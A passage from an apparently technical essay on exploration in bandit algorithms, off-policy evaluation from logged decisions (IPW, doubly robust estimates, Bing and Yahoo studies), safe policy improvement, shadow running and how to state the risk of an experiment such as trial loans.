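The argument uses a world that the system could confuse with the real one, in which B still succeeds 60 percent of the time but A succeeds slightly more often than B. In that world, the probability that $n$ trials of A look like a 50 percent success rate is roughly $e^{-n \cdot \text{KL}}$. If the system then gave up on A, it would lose a fixed amount on every later decision. To keep that expected loss small, the probability of being misled must fall to about $1/T$, which takes about $\ln T / \text{KL}$ trials of A. The system can't tell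 in advance which world it is in, so it must make those trials in the real world too.

For arms A and B, the divergence is about 0.0204, so A needs about 49 trials for each unit of $\ln T$. That comes to about 450 trials in 10,000 decisions, and about 113 more each time the number of decisions grows tenfold. Exploration never ends, but its share shrinks towards zero. These figures are approximate because the theorem describes only the long run.

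With 0.1 successes lost per trial, 450 trials lose 45, while explore-then-commit lost 36 in the earlier table. These figures are consistent because whoever chose 300 trials per arm knew the gap between the arms, and a system that stops exploring at that point whatever the horizon has linear regret, since it sometimes commits permanently to the wrong arm.

The theorem depends on the phrase "every environment of a given class". A system that always takes A has no regret in a world where A is best. Knowing that the two success rates add up to 1.1, which made the greedy policy work earlier, would also remove the confusing world from the class. The theorem also assumes that success rates never change. If they drift, old results go out of date, and a logarithmic number of trials may be too few.

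Slivkins reports that a version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to the bound, while UCB1 matches the bound's logarithmic growth but with a larger constant. Both results concern average regret, and a rule with low average regret can still have rare runs with very large losses.

### Exploring without randomising

People often treat exploration and randomness as the same thing, but several of these rules explore without any chance at all.

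| Rule | Main guarantee | Next arm, given the history |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Regret of about $T^{2/3}$ if $N$ suits $T$ | Fixed |
| Epsilon-greedy | Regret of about $t^{2/3}$ if $\varepsilon$ falls at the right rate | Random |
| UCB1 | Logarithmic regret for fixed gaps | Fixed |
| Thompson sampling | Logarithmic regret for fixed gaps | Random |
| Gittins index | Highest expected discounted reward | Fixed |

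Anyone with the full record of a UCB1 system can calculate which arm it will choose next, provided its designers also set a fixed rule for breaking ties. In the example, the two indices are exactly equal in round 7.

There are good reasons to want a rule that doesn't use chance. An engineer can rerun a bad decision to see what caused it, and an auditor can check that the system followed its rule. An operator can predict what the system will do in a given state, which matters when the arms are settings on a chemical plant. A person who is refused a loan may also find "your score was below 600" easier to accept than "you lost a draw".

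Another common argument for deterministic systems, that they treat like cases alike, holds only while the system isn't learning. In rounds 4 and 5 of the UCB1 example, two identical visitors would have seen different designs because A's bonus had shrunk between the rounds. A lottery would at least have given both visitors the same chance of seeing each design.

Reproducibility is also a weaker argument against using chance than it seems, because computers produce their random draws from a starting number, or *seed*, and an engineer who has the seed and the software can replay every draw. The auditor needs the complete record, however. Slivkins proves that the posterior after a full history is the same whichever algorithm collected it, but can depend on the algorithm when some rounds are missing. Making the draws predictable in advance is harder, because anyone who could see the seed beforehand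 could also exploit it.

The strongest argument for randomising is that an analyst can later use the records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. In round 4 of the Thompson example, the system had a 0.30 probability of taking B, and it can log that number as the propensity needed for the estimate. UCB1 chose A with probability 1 in the same round, so its record of that round can't be used to estimate how a policy that chose B would have performed.

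Randomising also helps when results arrive late. If a lender waits two years for repayments and does not count loans still running as trials, the UCB1 index for each type of loan stays unchanged throughout those two years. UCB1 would therefore give every applicant the same type. Thompson sampling would make a fresh draw for each applicant and spread the loans over any types that might still be best.

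Randomization also protects against opponents. If a fraudster can predict which of two security checks a payment system will use next, and always prepares for that one, the system stops none of 1,000 attempts. Against the same sequence of preparations, using one of the two checks every time would have stopped at least 500. Any deterministic rule has this weakness if the opponent knows the rule and its history.

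### Combining the two

Many systems can get most of the benefit of chance while keeping most decisions predictable. The simplest design reserves a *fixed share* of cases for trials. A website might show 2 percent of visitors a random design and everyone else the design with the better average. If B has the better average, the trials lose 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001 successes per visitor, or 10 over 10,000 visitors. Regret grows linearly because the share never falls. But the operator can state the rate of exploration in one number, and will eventually detect it if A becomes the better design.

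*Scheduled trial periods* confine exploration to times when staff are ready to watch it. An operator who doesn't know how long the system will run can use what Slivkins calls the doubling trick, restarting the algorithm in phases that are each twice as long as the last. With explore-then-commit, every phase then opens with a trial period. Slivkins considers it impractical to discard all earlier data at each restart, and an operator could reasonably keep it if conditions have not changed. Scheduled trials can mislead if the trial weeks are unusual. A shop that tries its new prices only in December can't separate their effect from that of Christmas unless it assigns old and new prices at random within the period.

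A third design runs trials only where the *top actions are nearly tied*, so that a wrong choice loses little reward. The system should treat actions as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, not when their averages are close. After the first two rounds of the example, the averages are 1 for A and 0 for B, so a system that compared averages would never try B again. The confidence intervals still overlap, because they are very wide after one trial each. An algorithm called *successive elimination* uses this test. It alternates between the arms until one arm's upper confidence bound falls below the other's lower bound, then drops the weaker arm. Slivkins proves that its regret is of the same order as UCB1's. Conservative UCB, a variant of UCB, instead limits how far total reward may fall below that of a baseline policy.

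Any of these designs can use *seeded and logged randomisation*. The system might combine each case number with a secret key, turn the result into a number between 0 and 1, and run a trial whenever that number is below 0.02. An applicant who reapplies under the same case number gets the same draw, and staff without the key can't steer a favoured applicant into the trial. For each decision, the log should record the propensity, the software version and the data the rule used, because a propensity that an analyst reconstructs months later may be wrong if someone has changed the software since.

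### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

A system that makes different choices for different cases may not need deliberate exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) starts from the objection that exploring can be wrong or too expensive. A doctor who gives a patient a treatment other than the one that seems best may act unethically, and a shop that shows a customer an unsuitable advertisement may lose that customer for good.

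They study a *contextual bandit*, in which the system sees a list of features $X$ before each choice. Arm $i$ gives an average reward of $X^{\top} \beta_i$, a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights $\beta_i$. The greedy algorithm estimates each arm's weights by ordinary regression on that arm's own results, and takes the arm with the highest predicted reward. With two arms, they prove that its regret grows only logarithmically, which no algorithm can improve on in this setting except by a constant factor. The proof assumes that cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution and that few of them lie close to the boundary where the two arms are equally good. It also relies on a condition called *covariate diversity*, which requires some $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

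$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[X X^{\top} \mathbf{1}\{X^{\top} u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0.$$

Here $u$ is the difference between the two arms' estimated weights, so $X^{\top} u \ge 0$ holds for the cases that the greedy algorithm would send to the first arm. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how far those cases spread from zero in the direction where they spread least. The condition therefore guarantees that each arm keeps receiving a steady share of cases, varied enough to correct every weight, however wrong the current estimates are. It holds for features drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and cut off at some distance, and for independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability.

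There is some evidence that the greedy algorithm also does well on real data. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

But the condition fails for an ordinary model with an *intercept*, a constant that lets one arm be better than the other on average. Suppose each case has one feature $z$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Arm A succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.1z$ and arm B with probability $0.6 - 0.1z$, so B is better for three quarters of cases. After a few unlucky trials, the system estimates B's success rate as $0.2 + 0.1z$. If its estimate for A is accurate, it predicts at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.3 for B in every case. It never tries B again, and loses about 0.11 successes per case from then on. The cases cover the full range of $z$, but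 no value is extreme enough to offset the error in the intercept.

A model without an intercept avoids this trap by assuming that the two arms are equally good whenever every feature is zero, which is a strong assumption about two drugs or two prices. Without features, the trap is typical, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that modest optimism does not prevent it. Shrinking UCB's bonus too far can therefore lead to the same trap.

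A decision maker may not know whether the diversity condition holds, so Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called *Greedy-First*, which begins greedily. After $t_0$ rounds, it starts checking whether the data for each arm are growing in every direction, by comparing the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum X X^{\top}$, summed over the cases given to that arm, with $\lambda_0 t / 4$. If the eigenvalue for any arm is below this threshold, the system switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. In the example with $z$, B's data would stop growing and trigger the switch.

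Greedy-First has logarithmic regret even without the diversity condition. When there are two arms and the condition holds, it most likely never explores. The user has to supply $\lambda_0$ or estimate it from early data, and a poor choice can cause needless exploration.

The test gives the same result for an arm that had bad luck and an arm that is worse for everyone, because a greedy system stops using both. Greedy-First therefore always switches eventually if one arm is best for nobody. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the decision maker could discard the arm at that point instead. A hospital, for example, could drop the drug based on the evidence it has, or give it to some patients at random to find out whether the early results were bad luck.

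## Counterfactual tests from recorded decisions

A website that shows 2 percent of its visitors a random design collects data on designs it never adopted. An analyst can use these data to estimate how another policy for choosing designs would have performed over the same period, without showing anyone a new page. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation* because the policy being evaluated differs from the one that produced the data, which is called the *logging policy*.

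Comparing the average outcomes of two actions can make the worse action look better. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78 percent) and a less invasive procedure in 289 of 350 (83 percent). But surgery had the higher success rate both on small stones (93 percent versus 87 percent) and on large ones (73 percent versus 69 percent). Its overall rate was lower because doctors used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size was a *confounder*, meaning that it influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

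### Reweighting the records

The analyst can correct for stone size by giving each patient a weight of one divided by the chance that a similar patient got the same treatment. Only 87 of the 357 patients with small stones, or 24 percent, had surgery, so each of those 87 counts as about 4.1 patients. Each surgical patient with a large stone counts as only 1.3. With these weights, the estimated success rate is 83 percent if everyone has surgery and 78 percent if everyone has the other procedure, nearly the reverse of the raw figures.

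In general, let $x$ be the recorded features of a case, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\mu(x,a)$ the mean reward of action $a$ in such a case. The logging policy took $a$ with propensity $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and the new policy $\pi$ would take it with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. The *inverse propensity weighting* (IPW) estimate of the new policy's mean reward, $V(\pi)$, is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

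It is unbiased because the propensity cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)\right]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\right] = V(\pi).$$

The cancellation works only if $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is above zero wherever $\pi(a \mid x)$ is, a condition called *overlap* or common support. The propensities in the formula must also match the probabilities the system used. If the log records 0.005 for an action the system took with probability 0.004, the estimate for that action will be 20 percent too low on average.

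The derivation also assumes that no hidden cause affected both the action and the outcome. If the doctors also kept frail patients away from surgery and nobody recorded frailty, the corrected 83 percent is wrong too. A computer that picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on recorded features, meets this condition by design.

### What 5 percent of exploration buys

Suppose a website logs 100,000 decisions. It takes its established action 95 percent of the time and spreads the other 5 percent evenly over ten alternatives, so each alternative has a propensity of 0.005 and gets about 500 trials. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The analyst wants to estimate the average reward if the website always took one of the alternatives, whose true mean reward is 0.1.

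Each yes from that alternative enters the sum with a weight of 200, and every other record contributes zero. The expected square of a term is 0.005 × 0.1 × 200² = 20, so its variance is 20 − 0.1² = 19.99. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{19.99}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.014.$$

A 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.07 to 0.13, which is about as precise as 500 trials allow. Halving the error takes four times as much exploration, either by logging 400,000 decisions at the same exploration rate or by raising the rate to 20 percent. If each exploratory decision yields 0.05 fewer successes on average than the established action, collecting the first record lost 250 successes, and collecting the more accurate one would lose 1,000.

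The website's operators can get more from the same budget by deciding beforehand what they want to learn. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set propensities so that later estimates have the smallest error. If only one alternative is a serious candidate, giving it the whole 5 percent cuts the standard error of its estimate to about 0.0045 with the same number of trials, but provides no data on the other nine.

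Capping the weights is a common way to make the estimate steadier without more trials, but it also biases the estimate. In this example, a cap of 20 would shrink the expected estimate from 0.1 to 0.01. A cap can still be useful in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments at YouTube with a recommender trained on logged data, where viewing time fell by 0.52 percent when engineers raised the cap from about 20 to about 148.

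An ordinary A/B test, which splits visitors at random between two policies, also produces a log of this kind. Jeunen (2026) points out in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that when both policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about which policy is better. If two deterministic policies agree in 90 percent of cases and the test splits traffic evenly, weighting by propensity removes those cases and cuts the variance of the estimated difference to about a tenth. Jeunen proves that, with the best constant subtracted from the rewards, this estimate never has a higher variance than the usual difference in averages, and supports the result with simulations.

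### When the records contain no chance

Under a deterministic policy, every untried action has a propensity of zero. Its weight would be 1/0, and there is no record to weight. A bank that refuses everyone who scores below 600 would have the same records whether 90 percent of those people would have repaid or only 40 percent, so it can't find out which is true by reweighting them.

The records narrow the new policy's mean reward to a range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the new policy changes the action in 10 percent of cases, that range is 0.1 wide, even with unlimited data. Bottou and colleagues build this limit into their estimates. They drop the records with extreme weights and then calculate two intervals, one for uncertainty from the limited sample and one for uncertainty from poorly explored actions. More data of the same kind will narrow the first interval, but if the second is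 wide, the system needs to explore differently.

To get a single number, the analyst must make an assumption about the untried actions. The bank might assume that applicants scoring 599 repay about as often as those scoring 601, which would support a small change in the cut-off but not a large one. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes methods that extrapolate rewards or restrict the policies under consideration, and notes that these methods cannot handle deterministic logging or entirely new actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats fully deterministic logging as a harder problem than a log that lacks some actions.

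### Adding a model of the rewards

The *direct method* fits a model $\hat{\mu}(x,a)$ to the recorded outcomes and averages its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat{\mu}(x_i,a).$$

Because it has no large weights, this estimate usually varies much less than IPW. It also gives a number for actions nobody has tried, but only by extrapolation. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly in cases that do not matter for evaluating that policy.

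The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the direct method and uses the recorded rewards to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat{\mu}(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat{\pi}_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat{\mu}(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_0$ is the propensity the analyst believes to be right. For a logging policy that does not change over time, Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is

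$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}_0(a \mid x)}\right)\bigl(\hat{\mu}(x,a) - \mu(x,a)\bigr)\right].$$

The two errors multiply, so the bias disappears if either the propensities or the model is exactly right. The table uses the alternative with a true mean of 0.1, with a logged propensity of 0.005, a true propensity of 0.004 and a model prediction of 0.12 for the mean.

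| Estimate | What has to be right | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | Propensities | 0.080 |
| Direct method | Model | 0.120 |
| Doubly robust | Either one | 0.104 |

None of the three can correct for a hidden cause, which can bias both the model and the estimated propensities. A model also cannot remove the randomness in each outcome. With correct propensities and a perfect model, the standard error in the website example falls only from 0.0141 to 0.0134, because the features do not predict which visitor will say yes. The gain would be larger if the features predicted this.

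Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public classification datasets, in which each example is labelled with its category. They kept only the result of one random guess per example and used the full labels to calculate the true value being estimated. Over 500 repetitions, IPW and the doubly robust estimate were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate had the smaller error. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted the data badly.

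### Bing and Yahoo

Bottou and colleagues used reweighting on Microsoft's Bing search engine. An advertisement needed a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results, and they wanted to know the effect of raising or lowering all the reserves. For each page, the engine multiplied the reserves by a random number with a mean of 1 that fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 percent of cases. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks.

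They then estimated the number of prominent advertisements, clicks and revenue at other reserve levels, and checked these estimates against a second set of pages where Bing had lowered the reserves by about 18 percent. The estimates matched the measurements closely. The random reserves slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements compared with a group of pages without randomisation, but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

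The researchers could also use the same log to estimate the effect on clicks of much larger changes to the reserves, by weighting each record by the probability of the page instead of the probability of the multiplier. This works because users see the advertisements but not the scores behind them, and many different multipliers lead to the same page.

Yahoo's researchers used a simpler method called *replay*, which they had first sketched in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). Yahoo showed some visitors a news story chosen uniformly at random. To test a new algorithm, the researchers fed it these visits one at a time. If it picked the story the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise they discarded the visit.

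*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proves that the visits kept this way follow the same distribution as a live run if visits are independent and conditions do not change. Replay can therefore test algorithms that learn as they go. But with about 20 stories available at any time, it discards about 95 percent of visits, leaving roughly 2 million of the 40 million in the paper's main dataset.

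A fixed policy's replayed click rate was very close to its live click rate on each of ten days. For learning algorithms, business rules that Yahoo had not logged changed the live results, so the researchers compared the ratio of replayed to live clicks across algorithms. The ratios moved together from day to day, which suggests that replay could be used to compare algorithms even when its estimates of their absolute click rates were wrong.

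A single replay can be unreliable even if the method is unbiased. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that chooses one of two arms based on its first visitor and then never switches. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The algorithm's expected reward is 0.5, but every replay gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, however long it runs.

Pinterest's recommender engineers still use this method. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), they average the outcomes of the logged random actions that match what the new policy would have chosen. They chose this over more data-efficient estimators because it is simple and easy to audit.

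### How reliable are the estimates in practice?

Recent evidence is encouraging where a company has good exploration data and can check its estimates against live tests. In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Netflix researchers estimated how much each curated row of titles on the home page added to viewing. They compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests that removed rows and measured the loss. A straight-line fit to the estimates accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the test results ($R^2 = 0.82$). However, 11 tests is a small sample, and the researchers tried several estimators before settling on one. If they used the same tests to choose it, the fit may overstate the method's accuracy.

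Such comparisons can also leave out the harder cases. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) validates its method only on ranking systems that had changed little or not at all between the offline evaluation and the A/B test.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested the estimators under less favourable conditions. Its benchmark covers policies that rank people and treat a fixed share, for example by sending a retention offer to the 20 percent of customers most likely to respond. With exact propensities, IPW failed in 6.3 percent of the test settings. When the analyst had to estimate the propensities from the data, it failed in 37 to 63 percent, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed. This is a strong reason to log the propensity at the time of each decision.

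A common warning sign of weak overlap is a low *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. For the website's single alternative, it is about 500 out of 100,000. In Li's benchmark, it predicted fairly well which logging policies would give poor estimates, but it was a weak guide for ranking candidate policies within one log. When the propensities were modeled badly, it tended to rank the riskier settings as safer.

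The benchmark also measured the bias that arises when an analyst chooses and evaluates a policy on the same records, which makes the chosen policy look better than it is. Even if all ten of the website's alternatives had a true mean of 0.1, the one that looked best would score about 0.12 on average. Li found that fitting only the reward model on separate data made this bias worse. Fitting the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent, but the result then describes the fitting procedure rather than the exact policy fitted to all the data.

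Li simulated the logging and kept every propensity at or above 0.02, so the failure rates are not estimates for any real company. This minimum probably makes the benchmark easier than many real logs, since the alternatives in the website example have a propensity of only 0.005.

An accurate estimate can still mislead if the log records the wrong reward. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the online marketplace Thumbtack, considers marketing messages whose intended outcome, such as a purchase, takes weeks to appear. Teams therefore often train on a substitute that they can measure sooner. In the paper's simulation, the substitute had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across individual users, but the messages that scored best on the substitute were worst for the real outcome. The policy that maximised the substitute did 50 percent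 worse than choosing messages at random.

### Deploying only when a lower bound beats the baseline

A new policy's estimated performance may exceed the baseline policy's only by chance. *High-confidence policy improvement*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore deploys a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is above the baseline's performance. The user chooses the failure probability $\delta$, and the baseline stays in place if no candidate passes.

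Suppose the website's established action has a mean reward of 0.15, measured almost exactly from 95,000 records. One alternative has an estimated mean of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.019. With $\delta$ = 0.05 and a normal approximation, the lower bound is 0.18 − 1.645 × 0.019, or about 0.149, so the website keeps its established action. With four times the exploration and the same estimate, the bound rises to about 0.164 and the alternative passes. If the website tests all ten alternatives, it should divide $\delta$ among them, which lowers this bound to about 0.156, still above 0.15.

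The normal approximation can fail when a few records have very large weights. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this approximation by using only the range of the terms, 0 to 200, but in the original example it gives a margin of 0.77, which is too wide to be useful for a reward that cannot exceed 1. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed variance, gives a margin of about 0.07. That would put the lower bound at 0.11, well below the baseline.

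Mixing the new policy with the baseline can tighten the bound because it keeps the weights smaller. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a version that tries eleven mixtures, from entirely new to entirely baseline, and returns the one with the highest lower bound. The paper also used this method as a competitor in its own tests, including at $\delta$ values of 0.9 and 1, where the guarantee is almost meaningless.

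Thomas and colleagues later extended the idea to *Seldonian algorithms*, first in a preprint of 2017 and then in a journal article of 2019. These algorithms let the user set limits on other kinds of behaviour besides average reward. If $g(\theta)$ is above zero whenever a solution $\theta$ breaks the limit, an algorithm $A$ given random data $D$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(g(A(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

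When the data do not support any candidate, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as meeting the limit. The preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges that an algorithm could qualify by always returning this answer, so a useful one has to return it as seldom as the evidence allows. Falling back on the baseline does not guarantee good behaviour either, because the paper does not assume that the baseline meets the limit. In some applications, the system has to make a decision even when the algorithm finds no solution.

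*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) tested two methods of this kind on simulated problems with several rewards, with the allowed failure probability set at 0.1. Both methods failed less often than that at every dataset size, while a method that only maximised a weighted sum of the rewards failed often, even with plenty of data.

The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times it changes nothing. Suppose a company tests 100 harmful changes and 5 good ones, with $\delta$ = 0.05. On average, up to 5 harmful changes could pass. If all the good ones pass too, half of the changes the company deploys might be harmful. The guarantee also has to come from the algorithm that selects the solution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate an existing model that someone else trained by another method.

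### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, a new system receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old system's decisions take effect. Engineers can see whether the new system crashes, how quickly it responds, and how often it disagrees with the old one. They can also have experts review the disagreements before the new system affects anyone.

For some tasks, shadow running also measures accuracy. Bottou and colleagues explain that replaying data works when the analyst knows every step between the changed component and the measured result. An image classifier meets this condition because the correct label of a photograph does not depend on the classifier's output. Loan decisions fail it because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

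Shadow running is more informative when the old system explores. Suppose the new system's choice differs from the website's established action in 10,000 of 100,000 cases, and is always one of the ten alternatives. In about 50 of those 10,000 cases, the old system will have tried the same alternative at random, and the analyst can reweight those 50 outcomes. Without random trials, the analyst would know only where the two systems differ.

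Even complete labels would not be enough to test a system whose actions change its next input. Suppose new driving software runs in shadow mode, without controlling the car, and would brake for a cyclist a second earlier than the human driver. The car does not slow down at that point, so the software's later decisions in the log respond to scenes produced by the human's driving. Engineers can check its first decision but not how it would have handled the traffic behind a braking car. A simulator can show that only as well as it models the other road users.

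Slow reactions by people are even harder to capture. If a search engine shows too many irrelevant advertisements, users may learn to ignore them, and advertisers may change their bids when the rules change. A shadow system shows no advertisements, so it causes none of these reactions. Reweighted logs can miss them too. Bottou and colleagues randomized individual page views regardless of the user, and they explicitly estimated what would have happened if neither users nor advertisers had reacted. To measure those reactions, the search engine would have to keep the same users under the new policy long enough for their habits to change. It would still need some way to account for the advertisers, whose bids affect users under both the old and new policies.

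## What it means to state the risk of an experiment

The bank should state what could go wrong before it makes the trial loans, since neither old records nor a shadow run can replace them. A memo that calls the plan "low risk" gives managers nothing to check afterwards.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk by the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. They write the answers as a set of triplets,

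$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it does. Each scenario is really a category, since "a pipe breaks" covers breaks of many sizes, and the categories must not overlap.

The list for the bank's earlier probe of 100 loans has four lines. The band of applicants has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and the bank judges the band correctly 90 percent of the time.

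| Scenario | Probability | Average result | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band sound, bank opens it | 0.27 | gain of 20,000 | – |
| Band sound, bank keeps refusing | 0.03 | gain of 200 | – |
| Band unsound, bank keeps refusing | 0.63 | loss of 100 | 0.70 |
| Band unsound, bank opens it | 0.07 | loss of 10,000 | 0.07 |

Plotting the last column against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a *risk curve*. In their view, the risk is the whole curve, and its average is only a summary. They object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss as equal whenever the products match. For example, a 0.07 chance of losing 10,000 has the same product as a certain loss of 700, but only the first could ruin a small lender.

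### What the statement has to fix

A list like this can still be too vague to test. "Loss" could mean the bank's money, but a borrower who defaults is also left with a debt and a damaged credit record. A limit on the bank's loss doesn't limit the borrower's, so the statement has to specify both the harm and who bears it.

The size of a loss depends on the *baseline*. Compared with refusing everyone, the 100 loans cost the bank 10 in expectation. If the bank could have earned 1 per loan by lending the same money to its usual customers, the expected cost is 110.

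A probability also needs a time period. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers generally express it per unit of time, such as a year. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakdown each day comes to 31 percent over a year if the days are independent. For loans, the period has to run until the last one ends, because a bank that counts defaults after only three months will find very few.

The statement must also list its assumptions, because risk depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a case in Los Angeles, where someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

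Finally, the bank should name an event that ends the trial. It might make ten loans a month and stop lending after the thirtieth default. If it made all 100 loans in the first week, this rule couldn't prevent any losses, because the bank would have already made every loan by the thirtieth default.

A complete statement for the probe might read, "Lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants will cost the bank at most 220 more than refusing them, by the time the last loan ends. This holds with probability at least 0.95 if at most 40 percent of such borrowers default and they default independently. If 40 percent do default, we expect about 40 people to end up with damaged credit. We will make no new loans after the thirtieth default."

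### Five ways to write the number

The figure of 220 depends on assumptions about individual loans. Suppose the bank gains 5 on each loan that is repaid and loses 10 on each that defaults. A default rate of 20 percent then gives the average gain of 2 assumed for a sound band, and a rate of 40 percent gives the average loss of 1 assumed for an unsound one. With $D$ defaults among 100 loans, the bank's loss is $L = 15D - 500$.

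The *expected loss*, $\mathbb{E}[L]$, is the average loss over all possible outcomes. A *high-probability bound* is a number $b$ with $\Pr(L \le b) \ge 1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. A *chance constraint* uses a similar inequality, but the bank first chooses a limit $c$ and a tolerance $\delta$, then considers only plans for which $\Pr(L > c) \le \delta$.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases. Tan, Prashanth L.A. and Jagannathan, in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, define it at level $\alpha$ as

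$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \inf_{\xi}\left\{\xi + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(L-\xi)^+\right]\right\},$$

where $(y)^+$ is $y$ if positive and zero otherwise. The best $\xi$ is the *value at risk*, the smallest number that the loss stays within with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes. A *hard cap* is a limit that the loss cannot exceed in any case.

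The table gives all five for the probe, calculated as if the bank made all 100 loans.

| Form | Statement | What the bank must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 on average | A 0.3 chance that the band is sound, and the average result in each state |
| High-probability bound | At most 220, with probability 0.95 | Default rate of at most 40 percent, independent defaults |
| Chance constraint | At most a 2 percent chance of losing more than 250 | The same |
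| CVaR at 0.95 | Worst 5 percent of outcomes average at most 253 | The same |
| Hard cap | Never more than 1,000 | At most 100 loans, none losing more than 10 |

The expected loss depends on the prior. A manager who is sure the band is unsound expects to lose 100, while one who is sure it is sound expects to gain 200. The cap does not depend on the prior, but it is 100 times the expected loss, and a bank that approved only plans with small caps would run very few probes.

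The chance constraint is the most useful for comparing plans. A probe of 150 loans would have about a 14 percent chance of losing more than 250 if the band were unsound, so the constraint rules it out.

The three middle rows no longer hold if borrowers default together. If there is a one in ten chance of a recession in which 60 percent of borrowers default, the average loss in that recession is 400, and the overall chance of losing more than 220 rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, though the cap still holds. The verdict accuracy of 90 percent already implies some shared cause like this, because the bank could tell the two states apart nearly 99 percent of the time if defaults were independent.

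Kaplan and Garrick suggest expressing such doubts by using *frequency* for how often something would happen if the trial were repeated many times, and *probability* for a degree of belief. The bank doesn't know the frequency of large losses, so it should give a probability for each possible frequency. A loss above 220 would occur in about 4 percent of repeated probes if the band is unsound, and almost never if it is sound. Weighting these two frequencies by the prior gives 3 percent, but a manager who distrusts the prior needs to see them separately.

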